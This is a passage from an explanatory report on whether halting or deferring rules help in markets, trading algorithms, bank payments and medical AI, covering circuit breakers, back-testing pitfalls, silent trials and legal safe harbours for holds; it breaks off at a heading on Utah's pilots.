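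The working group measured how much prices jumped from one second to the next. These jumps became smaller soon after each halt, and the group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. But three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, and the first 15 minutes of the day are usually the most volatile, so prices would probably have calmed by 9:50 anyway. The group's members were also partly judging their own rules, because they were the exchanges and FINRA, which regulates brokers, with advisers from large trading and investment firms.

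The halt on 18 March is a better test because it came in the middle of the day, after the market had been falling for about two hours. In the five minutes before 12:55, the number of shares on offer at the best prices was similar to January's in most groups of securities. Unlike in 2010, traders had not left the market just before the halt. The index fell further after trading resumed and then rose before the close.

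*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* made a more careful comparison, allowing for changes that would have happened without the halts. Just after trading resumed, prices were more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. But investors also traded more, and especially bought more of the shares that had fallen furthest. It concluded that the halts helped stabilise the market overall. The exchanges' trade body, the World Federation of Exchanges, also reported in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility* that returns steadied and selling pressure eased, though its members run the circuit breakers.

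Hui Chen, one of the researchers behind the model, was more doubtful, asking in an MIT Sloan article whether it was necessary to pause so often during "a major fundamental shock". A pause helps most when prices are wrong for a temporary reason, such as a lack of buyers, and less when the bad news is real, because the price still has to fall.

The March halts do little to settle the argument about the magnet effect. On 16 March the index crossed the trigger one second after the opening, so traders had almost no time to rush to sell during normal trading hours. Futures had already fallen to their overnight limit before three of the four halts, so much of the selling had started before the share market opened.

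Even a shared pause did not stop all trading at the same moment. CME staff halted futures by hand about a minute after each trigger, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in those gaps. Exchanges also cancelled about 5,000 options trades that had reached the reporting system after the halts began. CME has since changed its rules so that futures reopen five minutes before shares, which gives investors some idea of the right price before they trade.

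A large fall doesn't always trigger a halt. On 3 and 4 April 2025, after the US government announced sweeping tariffs, the S&P 500 fell 4.8% and then 6.0%. The index lost more than 10% in two days, but the market-wide circuit breaker measures each day's fall separately, so it never halted trading.

### Betterment after the Brexit vote

On 24 June 2016, the morning after Britain voted to leave the European Union, US share prices fell sharply. Betterment, a robo-adviser (a company that uses software to manage customers' investments), made no trades for its customers from the market's opening at 9:30 until noon. It managed $4.8 billion at the time, according to Reuters' *Robo adviser Betterment suspended trading during Brexit upheaval*.

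Betterment suspended trading after the Brexit vote to avoid the high cost of trading in a volatile market. According to CFA Institute's *Controlling Trading Behavior Is a Slippery Slope for Advisers* (2016), it didn't want customers "trading blindly" before the market was more orderly. Its spokesman, Joe Ziemer, said in ThinkAdvisor's *Why Betterment Delayed Trading After Brexit Vote* (2016) that the suspension extended Betterment's rule, disclosed in its customer agreements, of never trading in the first half-hour of the day.

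The argument for waiting is reasonable for a long-term investor. Suppose a customer wants to sell $10,000 of a fund, and the market is so disorderly that selling now costs an extra 0.5%, or $50. Waiting until noon could save most of that. But if the fund falls another 2% by then, the customer loses $200, and Betterment loses almost nothing. A customer who has decided to sell may also care more about selling right away than about saving $50.

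The length of the suspension was harder to justify. In a comment on RIABiz's *Betterment shut down trading post-Brexit to dodge 'trading blindly into extraordinary volatility'*, Tad Borek wrote that ETF prices seemed extremely volatile only very early in the day, within the half-hour when Betterment never traded anyway. He also calculated that customers who sold after noon got less on average than they would have over the whole day, while buyers may have benefited by chance. This was one reader's analysis of price charts, but it shows how the same stop can help some customers and hurt others.

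Critics also objected to the secrecy. Betterment told financial advisers who used its institutional service about the halt, but not its ordinary customers, according to InvestmentNews' *Betterment's move to halt trading following Brexit vote sparks controversy* (2016). Competitors told American Banker that they had not suspended trading and would not have. Others in the industry thought the decision was sensible.

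People at Betterment, not its software, decided to halt trading. According to Finance Magnates' *What Betterment's Trading Halt After Brexit Teaches About Robo Advisors*, the company chose "to override its robots". The case is therefore poor evidence about whether a program can recognise when it should stop, but a program that blocked customers' orders when its confidence was low would leave them with the same risk.

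A commentator in the same article asked how long Betterment would have stayed closed if the market had kept falling. Customers had no way to know, and most didn't know that trading had stopped. When the NYSE halted trading on 18 March 2020, it announced that the market would reopen at 13:11:17, so investors could use the wait to decide what to do.

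## Can back-testing against past crises show that stopping helps?

A back-test replays a rule on past data to find out what it would have done. It can show that a halting rule would have stopped a trading program before earlier crashes, but it is weaker evidence that the rule will reduce losses in the next crash. There have been few crises to test on, and the people who choose the rule already know how those crises went. In medicine, a patient's records also don't show what would have happened if a surgical robot had stopped.

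### Replaying a rule

Suppose a firm wants to test a rule that halts its trading program whenever the program's confidence falls below 80%. A fair back-test has five steps:

1. Fix the whole rule in advance, including when the program restarts and what happens meanwhile to the shares it holds.
2. Replay the data in order, giving the program only the information available at each moment.
3. Record every stop, including the unnecessary ones.
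4. For each stop, compare the firm's profit or loss with what it would have been if the program had carried on.
5. Add up the differences, after trading costs.

Suppose the rule stops trading 60 times in ten years. Four stops come just before crashes and save $10 million each. The other 56 are false alarms that cost $0.5 million each in missed profits, so the rule gains $12 million overall.

Suppose one of the 56 stops came when the program was about to buy a hedge, a position that gains value when the firm's other holdings fall. The stop prevented the purchase, and the firm lost $15 million.

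| Effect in $ million | 56 ordinary false alarms | One stop prevents a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Four stops before crashes | +40 | +40 |
| Ordinary false alarms | −28 | −27.5 |
| Prevented hedge | none | −15 |
| Total | +12 | −2.5 |

A back-test of the trading program alone would probably miss the $15 million, because the loss is on the firm's other holdings.

The first result also depends heavily on how many crashes occurred in the ten years. With three instead of four, the rule would gain only $2 million, and with two it would lose $8 million. At these costs, the rule breaks even if one stop in 21 (about 5%) prevents a crash loss. In the test, one in 15 did (6.7%), but with only 60 stops the true share could plausibly be from about 2% to 16%, so the firm can't be confident that the rule pays for itself.

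The firm should also compare the rule with taking less risk all the time. Wang (2026) made this comparison in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, using AI models that traded US shares in replays of 2020, 2022 and most of 2026. When Wang instructed GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30% of its money in cash when the market was uncertain or investors were avoiding risk, the portfolio's largest fall in value was reduced by 9.4 percentage points. An instruction to keep 30% in cash at all times reduced it by 12.7 points.

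Neither instruction changed the return by more than chance could explain. The permanent rule kept somewhat more money out of shares, but it reduced the largest fall by at least as much per dollar kept out. The results, from only six pairs of runs for each instruction, show no sign that recognising uncertain markets helped beyond the effect of holding cash.

### Too few crises

Stopping in time in five crises out of five is weak evidence that a rule is reliable. A rule that failed in 45% of crises would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all five, so at 95% confidence the record is consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%. To bring that limit down to 10%, a firm would need 29 successes without a failure, and few markets have had 29 crises with usable data.

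Testing on more trading days doesn't help much if they contain the same five crises. The calculation also assumes the next crisis will be like the earlier ones, and distribution shift makes that doubtful.

Wang's results show that such tests can be unstable. In a first study, four risk rules together raised the average return by 7.3 percentage points. The rules included the cash instruction and a rule to sell any share that fell 8% below its purchase price. In a second study of the same periods, with one AI model instead of three, the same rules lowered the average return by 7.5 points. Both differences could be due to chance.

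The choice of crisis mattered more than the average result. In the second study, the rules gained 12.6 points in 2022, when prices fell slowly, and lost 25.5 points in 2020, when prices crashed and then rebounded. A firm that tested the rules on only one of those years would have adopted or rejected them depending on which year it chose.

AI systems can also behave differently from one run to the next. In Wang's main study, two runs of the same model on the same data, differing only in a random starting number, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. A firm should therefore replay each crisis several times and count how often the system stops.

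### Rules that fit only the past

Suppose a designer tests 100 halting rules on five past crises, and each rule is no better than a coin toss. Each has a 1 in 32 chance of making the right choice in all five. If the rules are independent, there is a 96% chance that at least one will have a perfect record, and the designer may well choose that one. Real rules are often variations on each other, which lowers this figure, but a designer can raise it by also trying different pause lengths and restart conditions.

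*Optimal Stop-Loss and Take-Profit Parameterization for Autonomous Trading Agent Swarm* (2026) tested many combinations of exit rules and recommended selling after a 10% loss instead of 25%. But it describes the search as effectively "in-sample", meaning that it chose and judged the rules on the same data. The study also had few trades relative to the number of combinations and didn't correct for testing so many.

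The usual remedy is to choose the rule on some of the data and test it on the rest. Doku recommends using such held-out data to check, before a system goes into use, that accuracy rises with the confidence threshold. But crises are rare, so splitting them leaves few for the test. A firm that chooses its threshold using three crises has only two left, and two successes out of two are consistent with a failure rate of up to 78%.

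Researchers can also estimate how often the rule that did best in the past turns out to be a poor choice. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) divides the history into 16 blocks, picks the rule that did best on eight of them, and ranks it against the other rules on the remaining eight. It repeats this for all 12,870 ways of choosing the first eight. The probability of back-test overfitting is the share of these splits in which the winner does no better than the median rule on the remaining blocks. If all the rules were equally good, this share would be about 50%.

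*Mitigating Return Drag and Regime Whipsaws in Sector Rotation* (2026) reports a figure of 85% for nine versions of a rule that switches a portfolio to a defensive position. The paper argues that the design is still sound because six of the nine versions performed identically, which suggests that the exact settings hardly matter within that range. But those six versions switched only four times in a 65-month test, so their identical results give little evidence about whether the rule would work in another crisis.

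Live results are a better guide than back-tests. In *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests*, Liu (2026) studied 1,726 rule-based strategies that banks and asset managers sold to large investors. The average risk-adjusted return fell from 4.1% in the back-tested year before launch to 1.0% in the first year of real use. The strategies that deteriorated most were those launched after unusually good periods for their type.

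Defensive strategies, the closest to a halting rule, deteriorated less than others. But a firm is probably most likely to adopt a halting rule soon after a crash, when the back-test includes a large recent saving. Liu's sample excludes strategies that firms tested and never launched, so it may understate the gap between back-tests and real results.

### Information from the future

A back-test can accidentally give a program information before it was public. Wang tested a simple rule that bought or sold shares after company news. When the test matched headlines to prices by date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade, because it could trade at the closing price on news that came out that evening. The rule lost 0.067% per trade when Wang used the time of publication instead. A halting rule tested with the same error would seem to stop just before bad news.

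Engineers can check for such leaks by replacing all the data after a chosen day with random numbers. What the program receives up to that day should not change. Wang planted leaks and found that checks on fixed days missed every one-day leak in the 2026 replays, while checks on days when the system made decisions caught all 48 leaks across the three periods. Checks for a halting rule should therefore fall on the days when the rule might stop the program.

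A language model may also remember the crisis. When GPT-5.6 Luna guessed how individual shares had moved in 2022 without seeing any market data, its guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with the real movements. For movements after the end of its training data, the correlation was 0.25. Remembering didn't improve its forecasts in Wang's study, but it could help a model to stop before a crash as famous as the one in 2020. Testing only on events after the end of a model's training data avoids this, but there may be no crises to test on.

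The choice of shares can also mislead. Wang used 56 companies that are large today, and in 2020 they gained 40.1%, compared with 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Such a list leaves out companies that later shrank or failed, so carrying on looks safer than it was.

*Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) reports that the same strategy can give materially different results in different back-testing programs. Repeating an important test in a second program is an easy precaution.

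### Prices that would have been different

A simple back-test assumes that stopping leaves prices unchanged. Suppose a program kept selling as a share fell from $100 to $80. If the firm tests a rule that stops at $95, the back-test still shows the price falling to $80, so the firm seems to have missed its chance to sell. But if the program's own selling caused half of the fall, the price might have reached only $90, and the back-test makes stopping look worse than it would have been. If the program was buying, the back-test makes stopping look better than it would have been, because without the program's orders the price might have fallen below $80.

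*Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (Kamat, 2026) studied a program that decided which new crypto tokens to buy. A token still has a price after the program refuses to buy it, whereas a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Kamat notes that the program would have faced a different price if its order had moved the market. This matters less for small trades.

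The record can also have gaps. The program refused tokens 2,997 times in less than nine days, and only 49% of these refusals had a record of later prices. Some refusals came before tracking began, and a new refusal of the same token ended tracking for the earlier refusal.

The assumption fails most badly when many firms stop together, as they did in the crash of 2010. Each firm's back-test might correctly show that it would save $1 million by stopping alone, but these savings can't be added together if they all stop. A simulation with many trading programs could include their effects on each other, but its results would depend on its designers' assumptions about how traders react.

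### The medical counterparts

Retrospective deferral studies are the closest medical equivalent of a back-test. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) explains that if researchers have both the machine's answer and the clinician's answer for every deferred case, they can directly count how many more correct answers deferring produced. For example, if a system deferred 1,000 scans, of which clinicians read 850 correctly and the machine would have read 700 correctly, deferring produced 150 more correct answers.

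When the machine's answers to the deferred cases are unavailable, researchers can compare cases just above and just below the confidence threshold. If the threshold is 85%, patients at 84% and 86% should be much alike, except that those at 84% went to a clinician. A jump in accuracy between the two groups shows the effect of deferring, but only near the threshold, because patients at 50%, who may need a clinician most, are too different from anyone whose case the machine decided.

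Palomba and colleagues also assume that the treatment of one case doesn't affect another. This is usually reasonable for scans, unless deferred cases form a queue. Clinicians may act differently when they know that a machine has deferred to them, as they did in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, so old readings may not show how they would handle deferred cases.

In a silent trial, a system runs on current patients' data while clinicians work without seeing its output. Suppose a hospital does this for a month and finds that the system would have deferred 40 scans a night, but the radiologist on duty can read only 25. The hospital has found a serious problem without putting anyone at risk. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* says a silent trial can also show whether data arrive reliably and whether the system is too slow. It warns against treating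 such a trial as evidence of benefit, because the system hasn't influenced any decision.

To show that stopping helps, researchers have to study clinicians using the system. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* proposes a sequence of tests for models that help choose heart drugs. A silent stage, before clinicians use the model, would measure how often patients are of a kind the model can't support. Clinicians would then use it in studies of abstention, overrides and automation bias, followed by a randomised trial.

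Silent trials also complicate informed consent, according to *Transforming sepsis management*. A silent system might detect sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in a patient whose doctors have missed it, but the doctors would not see the warning.

Standards for silent trials are still poor. A review led by Adelaide University researchers found huge variation in how hospitals run them and measure the results (*Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, Adelaide University, 2026). Stronger evidence is also rare. Of the 1,357 AI medical devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025, only 2.5% had links to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated just three for clinical effectiveness, according to an analysis reported by HealthDay (2026).

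Simulated emergencies can show what happens after a stop. A hospital could simulate the same bleed for 40 surgical teams, have the robot halt for half of them, and compare how long the two groups take to control the bleeding. Researchers have already used mannequins to measure how much faster a team can remove a robot after training. Simulations are limited, though, because teams expect something to go wrong and a mannequin bleeds only as its designers intended.

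### Operations that nobody stopped

Back-testing a surgical robot on recordings of past operations may not show whether halting helps. Suppose engineers replay 500 recordings and find that the robot's halting rule would have triggered in 40 of them, including ten in which patients were injured. They might conclude that halting would have prevented ten injuries.

The recordings can't support this, because the operations continued past the point where the rule would have halted them, so they don't show how a handover would have gone. Some of the ten injuries might have happened anyway, and a surgeon taking over suddenly might have injured some of the 30 patients who were unharmed. If one in four of the 40 handovers had led to an injury, there would have been ten injuries with the rule as well. Back-testing is less limited for a small trading firm, because the share price continues after the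 firm stops trading.

*AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials and off-policy evaluation, a statistical method that uses records of decisions made one way to estimate the effect of making them another way. Off-policy evaluation works only if the records include some cases of the choice under study, so it can't estimate the effect of stopping from operations in which no surgeon stopped. If surgeons had sometimes stopped in similar situations, those operations could provide a comparison, although surgeons tend to stop when a patient is already in trouble.

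### What regulators require

In the EU, firms that trade by algorithm must follow *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which also has a UK version. Before a firm uses an algorithm, its testing methods must ensure that the algorithm works in stressed markets, doesn't contribute to disorderly trading, and can be switched off when necessary. The firm must also be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately.

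Every year the firm must validate its systems and stress-test them with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. These stress tests mainly measure capacity and don't show whether stopping would reduce losses. After six quiet months, even twice the peak might be lower than the volume in a crash.

The regulation's rules on shutdowns address the problem of 2010 more directly. A firm must be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions, and must test these arrangements every year. However, a firm testing alone can't easily find out what would happen if its competitors shut down at the same time.

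In February, the EU's financial markets regulator issued non-binding guidance (ESMA, 2026). It advises firms to consider retesting when they change a threshold or the logic of a kill switch, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large untested change. It also expects firms to count how often the controls that block faulty orders are triggered. A firm would learn from such a count that there were 60 stops, as in the earlier example, but not how many of them helped.

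US banks have more freedom. In April 2026 the three main federal banking regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from decisions based on a model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes back-testing as one way to compare a model's output with real outcomes, and also mentions testing a model on a different period from the one used to build it. Under the guidance, banks should consider the combined risk of models that share data or assumptions, which matters if several of a bank's trading models would stop together.

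The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and regulators won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance also leaves out generative AI, agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own), and simple fixed rules with no statistical or financial theory behind them. It might therefore not cover a plain rule to stop after a 5% fall, but it would cover a conventional statistical model that stops when its confidence is low. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from another of the three regulators, said the regulators planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI.

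### Test results as evidence

A firm accused of carelessness can use a back-test to show how it made its decision. The most persuasive test would be dated before the loss, use a rule fixed in advance, and list every stop, including the harmful ones. Review by people independent of the designers would also help, and the US guidance recommends it. The results also provide figures for Learned Hand's comparison of the burden of a precaution with the harm it prevents. In the first version of the example, false alarms cost $28 million and the rule prevented $40 million in losses, so adopting it looks reasonable.

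That argument is weaker if the test counted only the firm's own money. Suppose each false alarm also cost the firm's customers $0.3 million because they couldn't trade. Over 56 false alarms they would lose $16.8 million, more than the firm's $12 million gain. A customer's lawyer could use the test to argue that the firm took care to protect itself but not its customers.

The same document can also help the claimant show that harm of that kind was foreseeable, which someone suing for negligence normally has to do. If the firm's own back-test included a stop that prevented a hedge and lost $15 million, the firm can hardly say that nobody could have expected such a loss. The claimant would then ask whether the firm had addressed the problem, for example by letting the program complete hedges during a halt or by alerting a trader to buy them by hand. Inaction is especially hard to defend in the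 EU, where the trading regulation requires firms to remedy any deficiency they identify in their annual validation report.

A claimant can also use a back-test against a firm that rejected a halting rule. Suppose the test showed that the rule would have saved $12 million over ten years, and the firm rejected it and then lost its customers' money in a crash. The test would be evidence that a worthwhile precaution was available. The firm could answer that the result depended on only four crashes, but that may help only if it had the same doubts when it rejected the rule.

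The tests a firm discarded can matter as much as the one it presents. In American lawsuits, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other. If a firm tried 100 rules and kept only the best result, an opposing expert could argue that the rule's perfect record was probably luck. A record of every trial would let the firm's own expert correct for the number of rules tried. The opposing expert could also rerun the test in different software, and a very different result would damage the firm's case.

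Hospitals face the same problem with silent trials. Suppose a trial shows that the system would defer more scans than the night shift can read. If the hospital then hires another radiologist or delays the launch, the trial is good evidence of care. If the hospital launches the system anyway and a patient dies waiting in the queue, the trial report shows that the hospital knew about the danger.

This could tempt firms and hospitals to test less so that they have less to disclose. That would be risky, because EU trading firms have a legal duty to test, and elsewhere a claimant could argue that a reasonable firm would have run the test and found the danger.

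## Does any law protect a system or firm for stopping?

A few laws protect financial firms that delay a payment they suspect is fraudulent. These laws require some reason for suspicion, so uncertainty in the firm's software is not enough. Medicine has no close equivalent. US law protects the makers of some medical devices from many lawsuits, but this protection depends on how the device reached the market and applies whether or not the device stops.

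### What counts as protection

Suppose a bank's software holds a customer's $20,000 transfer for three days because it looks like a scam. The transfer was genuine, and the customer sues because the delay made them lose the house they were buying.

If a safe harbour covers a customer's claim over a payment hold, the claim fails even if the hold caused the harm. A law that only requires banks to be able to stop payments gives no such protection. Under such a law, the regulator can punish a bank that lacks the necessary controls, but it remains unsettled who pays for the harm when a bank wrongly stops a payment.

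The bank might also rely on a contract term that lets it delay payments. Such a term normally binds only the people who agreed to it, and courts can refuse to enforce unfair terms against consumers. Without a safe harbour or a contract term, the bank can still use its records as evidence that the hold was reasonable, but the court can reject that evidence.

### Holds by American brokers

FINRA's *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults* allows an American broker to hold a payment or a securities transaction if it reasonably believes that someone is financially exploiting the customer. The customer must be at least 65, or an adult who seems unable to protect their own interests because of a mental or physical impairment. The rule took effect in 2018 for payments and transfers out of an account, and FINRA extended it to securities transactions in March 2022.

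A hold under the rule works like this:

1. A person in a supervisory, compliance or legal role authorises it. The broker's written procedures must list the job titles of everyone with this power.
2. The broker immediately starts an internal review.
3. Within two business days, it gives the reason for the hold to everyone authorised to trade on the account and to the customer's trusted contact, often a relative. It can leave out anyone it suspects of the exploitation.
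4. The hold expires after 15 business days. The broker can add 10 days if its review supports the suspicion, and another 30 if it has also reported the matter to a state authority or a court. The maximum is therefore 55 business days, or about 11 weeks, unless an authority or court changes it.

FINRA's safe harbour protects brokers only under three of its own rules, which deal with commercial honour, misuse of customers' money and account transfers. It doesn't protect them from lawsuits. Many states do, through laws based on a 2016 model act by the North American Securities Administrators Association, which represents state regulators. The model act gives brokers immunity from civil liability if they delay a payment in good faith and with reasonable care. A broker's protection from lawsuits therefore depends heavily on which state's law applies.

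Software can't easily meet the rule's conditions by itself. Suppose a program screens 10,000 withdrawals, 50 of which involve exploitation. It flags 40 of those 50, along with 199 (2%) of the genuine withdrawals. Only 17% of the 239 flagged withdrawals involve exploitation, and the rule sets no minimum probability for a belief in exploitation to be reasonable. A compliance officer has good grounds for a hold after checking an alert and finding a confused customer and a new payee, but probably not when approving all 239 without reading them.

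FINRA also discourages excessive caution in other ways. *Regulatory Notice 17-11* warned that FINRA would look closely at any broker that placed an unusually large number of holds for its size and business. It also said a broker can't freeze a whole account because of one suspicious payment that involves only part of the money. A program that locked the whole account whenever its confidence fell would break this condition and leave the customer's regular bills unpaid.

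Rule 2165 doesn't require brokers to place holds, so a broker that ignores a warning sign doesn't break the rule. Its inaction may still cause other legal problems.

In August 2026, FINRA (2026) proposed a new Rule 2166 that would let brokers delay a transaction or payment for up to 10 business days if they reasonably believed fraud was involved. It would apply to adult customers of any age and cover identity theft and account takeovers. FINRA's first version, released for comment in January, allowed only five days. The new rule would be a safe harbour too, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (2026).

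SIFMA (2026), a trade body for the securities industry, supported the idea but wanted FINRA to make clear that firms could ignore the safe harbour and rely on their contracts instead. Brokers would then have a second defence, because a hold that did not meet the conditions of Rule 2166 might still be allowed under the customer's account agreement.

The same proposal would raise the maximum hold for older and vulnerable customers from 55 to 145 business days, about 29 weeks. A broker could use the extra time only if it had asked the relevant authority for an answer and not received one, and still reasonably believed that exploitation was going on. The National Adult Protective Services Association told FINRA that these investigations can take more than a year. Chris Iacovella, head of the American Securities Association, objected in March to "months-long freezes" for customers who had done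 nothing wrong.

Iacovella has a point, because the harm from a mistaken hold grows each week. Under Chow's rule, a broker should therefore need stronger evidence to continue the hold in week 20 than in week 1, but the proposal requires the same reasonable belief throughout.

### American mutual funds

A mutual fund normally has seven days to pay an investor who cashes in shares. A bill, the *Financial Exploitation Prevention Act of 2025* (H.R. 2478; Congressional Record, 2026), would let funds wait up to 15 business days if they reasonably believed that someone was exploiting an older or vulnerable investor. They could add 10 business days if they still believed it.

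The bill sets weaker conditions than the brokers' rule. A fund would not have to start an internal review, notify the investor's trusted contact or put the money in a bank account unless it extended the hold beyond the first 15 business days. An investor whose withdrawal was genuine could wait three weeks without any of these safeguards.

The bill has no clause that removes civil liability, although French Hill, a Republican congressman from Arkansas, told the House that it created a "safe harbor". It would lift the seven-day deadline, so an investor couldn't sue a fund for missing it, but other claims might remain. The SEC had already announced in 2018 that it would not pursue funds for such delays, and the bill would put that policy into statute.

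*Senate passes elder fraud bill letting mutual funds pause redemptions* (Almazora, 2026) reported that the Senate passed the bill unanimously on 18 November 2026 and that it then awaited President Trump's signature. States are also extending such powers to banks. Pennsylvania's Senate approved a bill that would let bank employees freeze transactions if they believed fraudsters were targeting an older person, according to *Senate OKs bill allowing banks to freeze senior fraud* (Altoona Mirror, 2026).

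### Australia's scam law

Australia has the strongest protection for a firm that is still deciding whether something is a scam. Its Scams Prevention Framework requires firms to act against suspected scams and protects them from being sued for doing so. Once a firm has reasonable grounds to suspect a scam, it must take reasonable steps to disrupt the activity or prevent losses, or face civil penalties. For a bank, this can mean pausing payments while it investigates.

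A pause of this kind could otherwise get the bank into trouble. National Law Review gives the example of a customer who complains that the bank failed to follow payment instructions. The safe harbour bars civil claims over an action to disrupt a suspected scam, as long as the firm:

- acts in good faith and complies with the rest of the framework;
- keeps the action proportionate to the activity and to what the firm should know about it;
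- promptly reverses the action, where practicable, if it finds that there was no scam.

The protection ends when the firm reasonably believes that the activity is or isn't a scam, or after 28 days, whichever comes first. It therefore applies only while the firm is unsure. The 28 days start when the firm first has grounds for suspicion, so a bank that waits 20 days before blocking a payment has about eight days of protection left. The safe harbour itself sets no deadline for notifying the customer.

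To decide whether an action is proportionate, a court would consider the possible losses from not acting and from acting when there was no scam. This closely resembles Chow's rule. Suppose a bank thinks there is a 30% chance that a transfer of A$50,000 is a scam, and a delay would cost an honest customer A$5,000. Letting the payment through has an expected loss of A$15,000, while holding it has an expected cost of A$3,500. If the chance of a scam were only 5%, letting it through would have an expected loss of A$2,500 and holding it would have an expected cost of A$4,750, so the hold would be hard to justify. The law doesn't require this calculation, but a bank that had done it would have a good answer to a claim that it overreacted.

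A bank that fails to stop a scam gets no such protection. According to Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 33, 2024-25*, consumers can seek redress through complaints schemes or sue if a firm breaks its obligations. Baker McKenzie's *Australia scams prevention draft code and rules released* (2026) reports that the government has also consulted on automatic compensation for scam losses under A$3,000. Together these measures push banks to stop payments, although a bank would lose the safe harbour if its hold were disproportionate.

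The framework is limited to scams, so it would not help a firm whose trading program halted because of strange prices. In May 2026 the government applied it to banking, telecommunications and some digital platforms, according to the Australian Treasury's *Albanese Government steps up industry protections to stop scams* (2026). Most of the obligations start on 31 March 2027, according to *Scams Prevention Framework*, a page by ASIC, Australia's financial markets regulator, so courts have had little chance to interpret them.

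New Zealand has proposed a similar defence for telecommunications companies, online platforms, web hosts and domain registrars, but not for banks. HGM Legal's *Fair Trading Act reform* explains that a provider would need reasonable grounds to believe that a user was running a scam, and would have to respond in good faith, proportionately and within 28 days of forming that belief.

### Delayed payments in Britain

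British banks must normally deliver a payment by the end of the next business day. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a bank's basic duty is to carry out its customer's instructions promptly, even if a fraudster has tricked the customer into giving them. Banks therefore needed legal permission to stop a payment and check it.

Since October 2024, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 have allowed UK banks to delay a suspicious payment until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order. The bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer, and it must need the time to contact the customer or a third party, such as the police. By the end of the first business day after receiving the order, it must tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it and any information it needs from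 them, unless doing so would be unlawful.

The regulations excuse the bank from the next-day deadline, but it must pay any interest and charges the customer owes because of the delay. If a delayed house deposit costs the buyer £90 in interest, the bank must pay it. If the sale falls through and the buyer loses £10,000, the regulations don't settle who bears that loss.

Britain also requires banks to reimburse most victims of these scams, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. Suppose a delay costs the sending bank £50 and a scam would cost it £5,000, half of a £10,000 loss. The bank would save money on average by holding any payment with more than a 1% chance of being a scam. But a 1% chance is unlikely to count as reasonable grounds for suspicion. The legal test therefore protects customers from a bank that would save money by delaying far too many payments.

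### Market makers that stop quoting

EU law excuses some market makers for stopping, but only from their duty to offer prices. Under Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/578, a firm with a market-making agreement must quote prices for at least half of the trading day. It can stop in exceptional circumstances, which include:

- volatility so extreme that it triggers an exchange's safeguards for most of the instruments in that part of the market;
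- war, industrial action, civil unrest or cyber sabotage;
- disorderly trading, for example because of many erroneous orders;
- problems that prevent the firm from managing its risks prudently, such as a failed data feed.

The exchange must announce market-wide events, but not a firm's own technical problems. There is no fixed number of hours after which every firm must resume.

A program that stopped because its data feed had failed would probably qualify. The case would be weaker for one that stopped because its model's price estimates were uncertain, unless the market was also disorderly or the exchange's safeguards had been triggered. If uncertainty alone were enough, a firm could withdraw whenever trading looked unprofitable and give low confidence as the reason.

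The firm may not need an excuse to stop quoting. On an exchange open for eight and a half hours, it could meet its duty by quoting for half that time. The rule would therefore do little to prevent the kind of withdrawal that left investors without buyers in May 2010. It also gives a firm no general immunity if its program causes losses in other ways.

### Approved and cleared medical devices

In the United States, the nearest medical equivalent is pre-emption, under which federal law overrides conflicting state law. A 1976 federal statute bars states from imposing medical device requirements that differ from federal ones. The Supreme Court treats the duties enforced in state injury lawsuits as such requirements, so pre-emption can end a patient's claim before a jury hears it.

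Whether federal law bars a patient's claims against a device's maker depends mainly on how the device reached the market. The FDA's fullest review, premarket approval, requires the maker to provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter with this approval burst during a heart procedure. The Supreme Court held that federal law barred the patient's claims, because the FDA had approved the catheter's specific design and the maker couldn't change it in ways that affected safety without permission.

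Most devices take a shorter route called 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) concerned a pacemaker wire cleared this way. The court allowed the patient's claims to continue because the FDA had checked for equivalence and had not set requirements for the wire's design. According to the two judgments, the average review took 1,200 hours for premarket approval and 20 hours for clearance. A cleared device can still have some protection if the FDA has set specific requirements for that type of device.

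Da Vinci robots are in the less protected group. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Da Vinci* (2026), the record of the recall over arms that had failed a diagnostic test, lists 510(k) numbers for the X, Xi and 5 models. A patient can therefore generally claim in state court that a da Vinci's design or warnings were defective, including how the robot behaves after a fault.

A future robot that performs surgery by itself might need premarket approval, and its maker would then have much more protection from liability. Suppose the FDA approved a robot that hands over to the surgeon when its confidence falls below 80%. It hands over at 78%, the patient bleeds, and the patient's lawyer argues that the threshold should have been 70%. A court would probably dismiss this claim, because allowing it would let state law require a different design from the one the FDA approved. The court would probably also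 dismiss a claim that the robot should have stopped when it carried on at 82%. The maker would be protected for following the approved design, whether the robot stopped or carried on.

The result could be different if a faulty sensor made the robot hand over when its confidence was really 95%. *Riegel* allows state claims that enforce the same requirements as federal law, so the patient could argue that this robot didn't match the approved design. Pre-emption wouldn't protect the surgeon or the hospital in either case, because it concerns requirements for the device, not the quality of their care.

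### Utah's pilots and the bills in Congress

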